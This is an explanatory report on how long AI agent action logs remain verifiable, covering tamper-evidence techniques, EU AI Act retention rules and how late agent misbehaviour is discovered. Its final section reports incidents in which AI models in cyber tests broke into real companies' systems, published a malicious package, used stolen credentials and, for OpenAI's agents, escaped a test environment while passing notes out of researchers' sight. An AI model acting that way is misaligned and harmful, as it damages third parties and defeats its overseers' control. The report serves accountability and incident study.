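# How long records of AI agent actions should remain verifiable

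## What a verifiable record is and what can make it expire

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search files, send email, change database entries or spend money. Its operator, the organisation that runs it, can log each call. An action record is the stored account of one call: which tool the agent used, with what arguments, when, under whose authority and with what result. People turn to these records after something has gone wrong, or someone alleges that it has, and by then the agent may have stopped running. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, note that an agent may produce records that "long outlive its own process".

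A record is verifiable if an outsider who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can check where it came from and confirm that nobody has changed it. The methods for this are older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agent runs, traces these methods back to Haber and Stornetta, who linked digests together to date documents. Its later examples are Schneier and Kelsey's logs for machines that an intruder might take over, and Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates.

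### One record of one email

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructed a teaching example in which a firm's document agent emails an attachment to someone outside the firm. The agent's own log entry has these fields:

| Field | Value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Finds the same event in other systems' logs |
| Agent | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Identifies the program that acted |
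| Subject | user:alvarez | Names the account the agent acted for |
| Tool | send_email | Gives the kind of action |
| Arguments | Recipient's address; digest of the attachment, starting 9f2c | Fixes where the email went and which file went with it |
| Authority | Grant g-5531, from the firm's authorization server | Points to the permission the agent relied on |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Places the step in order |

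The entry doesn't record whether the email was delivered. The mail gateway, a separate system that every external email must pass through, logged the delivery one second later. The authorization server had separately logged Alvarez's approval three seconds before the agent acted. The entry contains only a digest of the attachment, so anyone who wants to know what the agent sent must find the file elsewhere.

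Designers of such logs usually split each record into a payload and a proof. The payload is the readable content (prompts, tool arguments, outputs and reasoning text), and the proof is a small set of values for checking it. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft standard that lapsed in October 2026, puts a digest of the payload, a link to the previous record, a sequence number, the time and the agent's identifier in a header separate from the payload. A checker can then test the order and linkage of the records without seeing their contents.

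### A staffing firm as the running example

Suppose a staffing firm uses an agent to screen 2,000 job applications a day. For each application, the agent takes 50 recorded actions, such as opening the CV, looking up the vacancy, scoring the candidate, and drafting and sending a reply. That makes 100,000 action records a day, or 36.5 million a year if the agent runs every day. An applicant whom the agent rejected in March may ask for an explanation the following spring, when her 50 records are stored among tens of millions about other people.

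### How the proof works

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, the function used in most of the designs below, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same digest, changing even a comma gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. An investigator with a trustworthy digest made in March can hash today's copy of the rejection email and compare the two digests. A match proves that the content is the same, but not who wrote the email, when they wrote it, or whether anything in it is true. If the digest is stored on the same disk as the email, someone who alters the email can also replace the digest.

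**Hash chain.** A chain makes that replacement harder, because each record carries a value computed from the record before it. In Emirdag's draft the rule is

```
h(n) = SHA-256( c(n) || h(n-1) || t(n) || a )
```

where c(n) is the digest of the nth payload, h(n-1) the previous record's chain value, t(n) the time, a the agent's identifier, and the double bar means joining end to end. The first record uses 32 zero bytes in place of a predecessor. If someone edits record 40, its chain value changes and record 41 no longer fits.

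The chain cannot expose a change to the last record, because no later record depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event. A larger weakness is that an administrator with full control of the database can alter a record and recompute every value after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, acknowledges that a rewrite of the whole table can be detected only by comparison with a copy of the latest digest held elsewhere.

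**Merkle tree.** To tie record 40 to the newest chain value, a checker needs the chain entries of all the records in between. A Merkle tree shortens the job by hashing digests in pairs until one is left, the root. With four records:

```
             root
           /      \
         AB        CD
        /  \      /  \
       A    B    C    D
       |    |    |    |
      r1   r2   r3   r4
```

A, B, C and D are the digests of records r1, r2, r3 and r4. AB is the digest of A and B joined, CD is the digest of C and D joined, and the root is the digest of AB and CD joined. To prove that r3 belongs to the tree, the firm hands over r3 and two digests, D and AB. The checker computes C from r3, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD, then compares the result with the root already on file. The checker never sees r1, r2 or r4, so a rejected applicant's lawyer can check the applicant's record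 without reading anyone else's application.

The saving grows with the log. A tree over the firm's 100,000 daily records needs at most 17 digests per proof, or 544 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a log of 80 million events, which the firm would fill in 800 days, needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also defines a consistency proof, which shows that yesterday's log forms the unchanged beginning of today's. When its example tree grows from four records to seven, the old root and one further digest are enough to check this. A tree can prove that a record is in the log, but not that the log includes everything the agent did.

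**Digital signature.** The firm signs each record with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not when they did so. The firm, or a thief with the key, can sign a new record today and date it last March. Operators limit the damage by changing keys, at least once a year in Emirdag's draft. A certificate, in which a third party vouches that the public key belongs to the firm, normally has its own expiry date.

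**Trusted timestamp.** A time-stamping authority can supply the missing date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines the protocol. The firm sends a digest of the data, and the authority adds the time from a reliable clock and signs the two together. This proves that the data existed before that moment. If the firm later revokes its certificate, a checker can still accept a signature that the timestamp places before the revocation. But the authority sees only the digest and does not examine the data behind it. If the firm invents a record in June about an action in March, the record still gets a genuine June timestamp.

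An **anchor** is a digest of the log deposited with a party the operator does not control, so that later rewriting of the log can be detected. The firm might deposit its Merkle root with a time-stamping authority, a public log or a blockchain. Anchors matter most when a log is forked, meaning that it has two histories that share a beginning and are each internally consistent. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten forks, and their system detected none without an anchor and all ten with one.

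Records written since the last anchor can still be rewritten, so anchoring more often leaves fewer of them exposed. If the staffing firm anchors every 100 records, the gap between anchors is about a minute and a half. The same team estimated that anchoring this often would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records, the firm's daily volume, on a cheap network layered on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures assume particular fees, which vary considerably.

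An anchor shifts trust to another party but does not remove the need for it. Emirdag warns that an operator and custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress records, and that anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts will not notice. Whoever runs a public log can also deceive readers by showing them different versions of it, a weakness that Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

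### Four properties, each with its own end date

Whether the firm "still has" a record from March depends on four things: the record exists, a person can read it, an outsider can confirm that it is unaltered, and it belongs to a complete set. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

Deletion, planned or not, can make a record impossible to verify. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a storage migration loses one hour of the authorization server's log. The agent's entry for an email sent in that hour names no permission, and nobody can now establish whether there was one. Zhao argues that the correct finding is "undecidable", because a permission may have existed even though no surviving record shows it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if the payload store is gone and no other copy survives, an anchor proves only that a log existed.

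A record can become unreadable even when every byte is still on the disk. Operators often encrypt payloads, and nobody can recover the text once the decryption key is lost. Some operators destroy the key on purpose to make the data unreadable, which is called crypto-erasure. Carelessly deleting the key has the same effect, and the firm doesn't find out until somebody tries to open a file.

A record may stay unaltered for ever, but outsiders can lose the ability to confirm that it has. This happens when researchers break the hash or signature algorithm, when the firm loses its old public keys, or when a certificate expires and no timestamp shows that the signature came first. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard of June 2026, that a signature may fail to verify after its expiry date although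 the signed item "remains completely valid". A failed check years later is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Operators can renew a proof, but only before it lapses.

A record may be incomplete from the start. If the agent acts through a route that the recorder does not cover, the log has no entry for that action, and the proofs on the other entries still pass. Zhao describes a signed, chained log that verifies correctly but lists three external emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four. The gateway's log reveals the omission, but it has a deletion date too. If the staffing firm keeps agent records for five years and gateway logs for 90 days, then from day 91 it can no longer use the gateway's log to check whether the agent's log was complete, even if the signatures are still valid.

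### Why the question has two answers

How long a firm should keep its records is therefore two questions. The retention period is how long the firm keeps the payload, and the verification lifetime is how long an outsider can still check that a record is authentic and unaltered. *aiAuthZ* shows how the verification lifetime can outlast the retention period. Once a payload passes its retention period, a routine clears the encrypted content but leaves the row in place and adds an entry to the chain noting the redaction. The chain still verifies because its values depend on digests and decisions, not on the encrypted content.

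If the staffing firm keeps payloads for one year and proofs for ten, then in year five it can show that its agent sent a message at a certain time and that nobody has changed the entry since, but not what the message said. If the applicant kept the email, anyone can hash her copy and compare the result with the stored digest, provided the digest covers only the email and her copy matches the original byte for byte. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed mandates on agents, relies on the same property. Its log holds digests of sensitive values, which permits later disclosure without bulk storage of personal data.

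A record can also stop being verifiable while its text is still readable, usually through neglect. Nobody outside the firm can then check the text, so its weight as evidence depends on the firm's word.

### What pulls on the two periods

Four considerations pull on these dates, and they do not act on both equally.

The value of records in investigations is a reason both to keep them longer and to keep them verifiable for longer. An investigator who arrives late needs the record and a reason to believe it, and the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for certain logs may be over before anyone complains.

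Privacy is a reason to keep records for a shorter time, mainly the payload. The firm's records contain CVs, scores and the agent's remarks about named people, most of whom the firm never placed in a job. Proofs reveal much less but are not harmless. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering even a bare digest discloses that an interaction took place at a certain time.

Storage cost has the same effect, and again most of it probably comes from the payload. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the log took 512 bytes per event, or about 19 gigabytes a year for the staffing firm. Keeping whole CVs, prompts and model outputs for each of 50 steps could take many times that.

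Key-management risk affects both periods. If keys change yearly, keeping records verifiable for ten years means preserving about ten public keys, knowing which algorithm goes with each, and still being able to show that they belonged to the firm. Encrypted payloads need secret keys for as long as anyone may have to read them. If the firm loses one of these keys, it has in effect erased records early. If one leaks, the damage depends on how much it opens. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a single key for a batch of records yields the key to every record in the batch.

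## The minimum periods the law sets

The EU AI Act requires companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems, as the Act defines them, to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, but it has no rule on how long an outsider must be able to check those logs. The six-month minimum applies from December 2027 at the earliest. A compliance officer therefore has to find out whether and when the Act covers an agent before deciding how long to keep its records.

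### Is the agent a high-risk system?

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, if the EU product laws in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product, as they do for many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. An agent that books travel or sorts invoices will usually fall under neither provision, in which case the Act sets no log period for it, even if it could do serious damage.

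Annex III plainly covers the staffing firm's agent, which filters job applications and evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. Scoring a candidate from her CV is profiling, so the exemption does not apply to the agent. The firm could not avoid the Act by moving abroad, because the Act also applies to companies whose AI output people use within the EU, as the law firm Cooley notes.

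The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the application of the log-keeping articles, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of those articles. Many older guides give the previous starting date, 2 August 2026, which no longer applies.

| System | Log duties apply from |
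|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Systems already on the market when these duties take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. The exemption applies to each type and model, so if a vendor lawfully sold one unit before that date, later units of the same design are exempt too. It is unclear whether an agent's design changes significantly when the vendor replaces the underlying language model, which may happen several times a year. A firm relying on the exemption should expect to have to show what changed and when.

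The duties may shrink for AI in products. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it may limit several articles of the Act, including those on logging and log-keeping. The amendment also moved machinery largely out of the Act. The Commission must add matching requirements, including log-keeping, to the separate machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

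### What the system must record

*Article 12*, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to technically allow the automatic recording of events "over the lifetime of the system". The system must therefore be able to log events from its first day of use to its last, but the phrase does not set how long the logs must be kept.

The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, the logs must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for any other system, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

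Logging an agent's tool calls may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors fall short of Article 12 when people and AI share a task, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of human oversight. If that is right, the staffing firm should also log when a recruiter overruled a score, or approved a batch of rejections without opening any of them. Article 12 does not apply yet, but the argument fits the purpose of monitoring the system in use.

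Article 12 does not mention prompts, reasoning text or whole documents. A company could try to comply with short entries that hold digests in place of CVs, but that would be enough only if the entries still revealed risks. The six-month duty may therefore preserve much less than an investigator would want.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act divides the duty between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. If the staffing firm buys its agent from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. If the firm builds the agent itself, it is both.

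A company can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general office agent into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system. The original vendor must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not use its system for high-risk purposes.

Providers and deployers must both keep the automatically generated logs "for a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, "of at least six months". *Article 19*, on activeMind.legal, sets this rule for providers, and paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, sets it for deployers in almost the same words.

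The company must first work out which retention period suits the system's purpose. It must then keep the logs for that period or for six months, whichever is longer. If the suitable period is two years, for example, deleting the logs after six months breaches the Act.

The Act gives no method for determining the appropriate period. The best clue is in Article 12, which suggests that a period is too short if the logs disappear before anyone could reasonably have used them to identify a risk or monitor the system. A fault in an agent that plans delivery routes may show within days, while bias in a recruitment agent may emerge only when someone compares several rounds of hiring. The Commission may say more, since the amended Act now requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26, though not on Article 19.

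Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that the period starts separately for each entry when the system creates it, so a company can delete entries on a rolling basis. At 100,000 records a day, the staffing firm would hold about 18 million records at any time. It should also be able to show that it holds them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, includes proof of log retention among those gaps.

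**Logs under the company's control.** Both duties cover only logs that the company controls, and the Act does not define control. Suppose the staffing firm's agent runs in the vendor's cloud, calls a language model from a second company and sends email through a third. The firm controls its applicant database and any logs it has exported, while the vendor controls the log of tool calls. The model and email providers may delete their logs under their own policies, unless a contract or another law prevents it.

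Contracts have to fill much of this gap. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Neither provision guarantees the staffing firm a copy of everything, so it should negotiate a right to export the tool-call log and to be warned before the vendor deletes anything.

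The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a baseline for retention schedules. If an applicant asks why the staffing firm still has her log entries after four months, the firm can point to the Act. After six months it needs its own reason to keep them, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

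The wording also allows another rule to require deletion before six months have passed. In a narrow example from Article 26 itself, police who use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a convicted or suspected person must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use if the competent authority refuses permission.

**Financial institutions.** Banks, insurers and investment firms that are subject to internal governance requirements under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. The compliance officer for a bank's lending agent should therefore start from the bank's existing retention schedule, which may require keeping records for years.

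### Where the ten years come from

*Article 18*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep documents about the system for ten years: the technical documentation, the quality-management documentation, the papers of any outside assessor and the declaration that the system conforms to EU law. This requirement does not cover operating logs, despite the common claim that the Act requires companies to keep AI logs for ten years.

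Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Under Annex IV, this documentation includes test logs, which record how the system performed when the provider tested it, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The ten-year requirement does not cover the operating logs that the monitoring relies on.

The two periods also start on different days. The ten years run from the day the provider places the system on the market, whereas the period for each log entry runs from the day the entry is made. Suppose a vendor launches a recruitment agent on 1 February 2028 and six months is an appropriate period for its logs. The vendor must keep the technical documentation until 1 February 2038, but may delete the launch day's log entries on 1 August 2028. It must keep an entry made on 1 January 2038 until 1 July 2038, five months after the documentation period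 ends.

An investigator in 2035 could therefore learn in detail how the vendor designed and tested the agent but find nothing about what it did to a particular applicant in 2028. Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how documentation stays available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes, while Article 19 has no such provision for logs.

### When a serious incident happens

The Act sets no separate retention period for evidence of an incident, but it restricts what a provider may do to that evidence. *Article 73*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

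The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several member states. A first report may be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

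The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits reportable rights violations to those that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, but a single unfair rejection would probably not meet that test. Other agent failures may also fall outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be.

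After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it first informs the authorities. The European Commission's draft interprets "altering" broadly to include modifying log files, overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools.

Article 73 does not clearly cover routine deletion, such as a nightly job that removes old records, because it is not an investigation. But routine deletion can destroy the same evidence, and the draft treats changes to the availability of investigation data as relevant. The safe course is a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records, as soon as anyone suspects a serious incident.

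The staffing firm can lose many records by waiting to stop deletion. Suppose that on 10 October 2028 a recruiter notices that the agent has been marking women down since 1 March. If the firm deletes records after six months, those from 1 March to 9 April, about four million, are already gone. If the nightly deletion job continues until the 15-day reporting deadline, it removes another 1.5 million, so the firm might report on time and still have destroyed some of the earliest evidence of the fault.

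The draft's examples are not yet final guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* notice (2025) announced the draft on 26 September that year, and *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) gave 7 November as the closing date for comments. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

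*Article 73*, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies from 2 August 2026, so the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that place a system in the high-risk class do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so the reporting duty may cover little before then.

The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, has a stronger power to preserve records for the systems it exclusively supervises. Under the European Union's amending regulation, it can order a company to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance. These systems are mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that their providers will also send their serious-incident reports to the AI Office.

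The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. A provider that deletes its logs at six months may therefore have to answer an accusation four years later without them. National authorities supervise most other deployers, such as a staffing firm that buys its agent from an unrelated vendor.

### Does anything require tamper-evidence?

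Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require a hash chain, a signature, a timestamp or an anchor. A company could keep its logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit and still meet the six-month minimum. The draft guidance treats changes to log files after an incident as a problem, but does not require companies to store logs in a way that lets outsiders detect such changes.

Cybersecurity rules only partly help keep logs verifiable. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, output or performance. A system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can meet that requirement by complying with that law. It must then protect stored data against changes the user has not authorised. But in most disputes about an agent's log, the operator is under suspicion, and the operator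 can authorise changes.

Technical standards may add detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are working on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight to support the Act. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is also in preparation. Its stated scope covers logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, but does not mention tamper-evidence or a retention period. The detailed clauses may still address them, so a buyer would need to check the final text before treating a vendor's conformity with ISO/IEC 24970 as proof that its logs are trustworthy.

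These standards will be voluntary. Once the EU has listed a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but companies can also comply by other means. For now, a firm that wants verifiable logs has to specify them itself.

### Longer periods in other regimes

Several other regimes set longer periods and may appear on the same compliance checklist as the AI Act, but most concern different material. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is for model developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most capable models. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers securities brokers and dealers, and HIPAA, a US law, covers health information. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention.

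| Regime | What the company must keep | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | Information on serious incidents | 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later | Safety and security chapter, Commitment 9 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Earlier versions of model documentation | Until 10 years after the model's release | Transparency chapter, Measure 1.1 |
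| California SB 53 | Unredacted text behind published safety documents | 5 years | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Unredacted safety protocol and test records | Deployment plus 5 years | General Business Law, article 44-B |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications; core trading and account records | 3 years; 6 years | 17 CFR 240.17a-4 |
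| EU algorithmic trading | Order records of high-frequency traders | 5 years from the order | Delegated Regulation 2017/589, Article 28 |
| HIPAA | Security policies, and records of actions the security rule requires firms to document | 6 years from creation or last use | 45 CFR 164.316 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Times of activation, takeover requests and other driving events | No fixed date; capacity for about 2,500 events, or roughly six months' use | Section 8 |

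Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers should rely on the amended text, because its period may differ from the one in the table.

Only the rules for brokers, traders and cars clearly cover records of individual actions. People often mistake HIPAA's six-year period, like the Act's ten-year one, for a rule about activity logs. The six years apply to documentation, and the separate HIPAA rule that requires systems to record activity sets no retention period. Some organisations read HIPAA cautiously and keep access logs for six years anyway.

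The SEC rule and the UN regulation cover tampering as well as retention. A broker must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a complete audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original. A car's recorder needs adequate protection against manipulation, including deletion. Neither requires the kind of proof an anchor would provide, which an outsider could check without trusting the company or its equipment.

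### What the staffing firm has to do

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require the staffing firm to keep any of its agent's logs. It will from 2 December 2027, unless the agent was on the market before that date and its design has not changed significantly since. A cautious firm would plan to keep logs anyway, because a vendor's improvements to the agent may end the exemption without customers being consulted.

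As a deployer, the firm must then keep every log entry under its control for at least six months. It should write down why its chosen period suits recruitment, and six months will be difficult to defend. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if the deployer based it on the output of an Annex III system, and it sets no deadline for asking. If the firm deletes records after six months, it will struggle to answer an applicant who asks a year later.

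The amended Article 77 also allows national bodies that enforce equality law to request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the provider or the deployer. The firm therefore needs a named person who can suspend deletion, in its own database and at the vendor, on the day a complaint suggests more than a single mistake.

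## How late agent misbehaviour is discovered

The discovery lag is the time between an agent's action and someone noticing that the action was wrong. If the operator deletes the record in the meantime, an investigator has nothing to examine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough detail to work out several of these lags. In the summer of 2026 it searched its archives for break-ins its models had committed during testing.

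### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cybersecurity evaluations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in some tests built by an outside firm, Irregular.

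Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, because the company's website had the same name as the fictional target. It reached several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
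- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

None of the victims had raised the alarm. Anthropic wrote to all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned only in July that its model had written it.

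The review also missed some runs with internet access, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents. These runs included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the archive because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

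That model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

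Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The months in which the incidents occurred are enough to give a range for each lag:

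| Incident | Date of action | Date of discovery | Discovery lag | When a six-month rule would delete the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | October |
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182 to 242 days | July |

A six-month rule would have deleted all the January records by 31 July, and the incident was discovered on 1 August at the earliest. If Anthropic had suspended deletion when it began its review on 23 July, it would have saved only the entries made since 23 January.

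The AI Act did not require logs of these tests, because its duty to keep logs does not apply yet and would not cover a developer's trials of unreleased models. Anthropic could find the January incident because it had kept the transcripts for its own reasons.

Investigators also needed the transcripts after the discovery. On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It then read the transcripts more closely and re-ran the models from saved points in them, changing the evidence the models saw. By early September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR's investigation was to last at least eight weeks. A retention period therefore has to cover both the time before discovery and the investigation, unless someone imposes a legal hold as soon as the problem is discovered.

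### Other agents, and the regulator

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's agents spent months before the break-in leaving notes for each other without the researchers noticing. Two OpenAI employees described this at a security conference in August. The agents began in May and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, so the lag before discovery was at most 51 to 81 days, depending on which day in May they began. A single note may look harmless, so an investigator may need the whole series to see what the agents were planning.

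The extent of an incident can also become known later than the incident itself. After OpenAI's disclosure, researchers said its agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, caught misbehaviour in its own tests. It announced on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models misbehaved there too. The institute had deliberately given Claude internet access, so it had good reason to watch what Claude did there. Anthropic, however, believed its own tests were sealed off. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations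 in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Regulators act later still. The European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October 2026. On 4 December, Reuters reported that the companies were likely to face EU investigations, a story ΚΥΠΕ carried in Greek as *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January.

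By 4 December, seven to eight months had passed since the April incident and ten to eleven since the January one. Under a six-month rule, the companies would have been deleting their April records in October, when the Commission sent its questions. One question was whether the breaches had hit any EU-based organisations, and the companies could hardly have answered it without records.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Act exempts research and that lawyers disagree about its scope. Even where the Act's reporting duty clearly applies, it doesn't limit how long a company can take to discover an incident, because the deadline runs only from the day the company becomes aware of it. The Next Web points out that becoming aware can be expensive.

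### How long computer intrusions go unnoticed

Four incidents at one company, all in tests from the same supplier, are too few to show how lags are usually distributed. Security firms have much more data on human intruders. They measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before being detected.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the security firm's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025:

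| Type of intrusion | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All cases | Median 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 |
| Cyber espionage | Median 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program | Average 393 days |

The overall median is a poor guide to how late agent misbehaviour is discovered. It includes ransomware attacks, in which the criminals often reveal themselves by demanding money, whereas an agent that wrongly rejects applicants makes no such demand. In 14% of all cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker, and in another 34% from some other outsider.

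North Korean IT workers are probably a closer comparison. They get hired under false identities and work through accounts their employers give them. An agent also acts through legitimate accounts, so its harmful actions may look like ordinary work. But an agent should be easier to catch, because it may not be trying to hide and its operator can read its logs.

Many organisations keep security logs for 90 days. Mandiant warns that they cannot establish how the attacker got in when an intrusion lasts as long as the BRICKSTORM cases, and Kutscher (2026) recommends in *M-Trends 2026* that logs be kept well beyond 90 days. The same limit could have affected Claude's victims. An organisation with 90-day logs that heard from Anthropic on 27 July could look back only to 28 April. If the victim of the January break-in kept logs for 90 days, it would have had none from the time of the break-in, and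 the only detailed record might have been Anthropic's.

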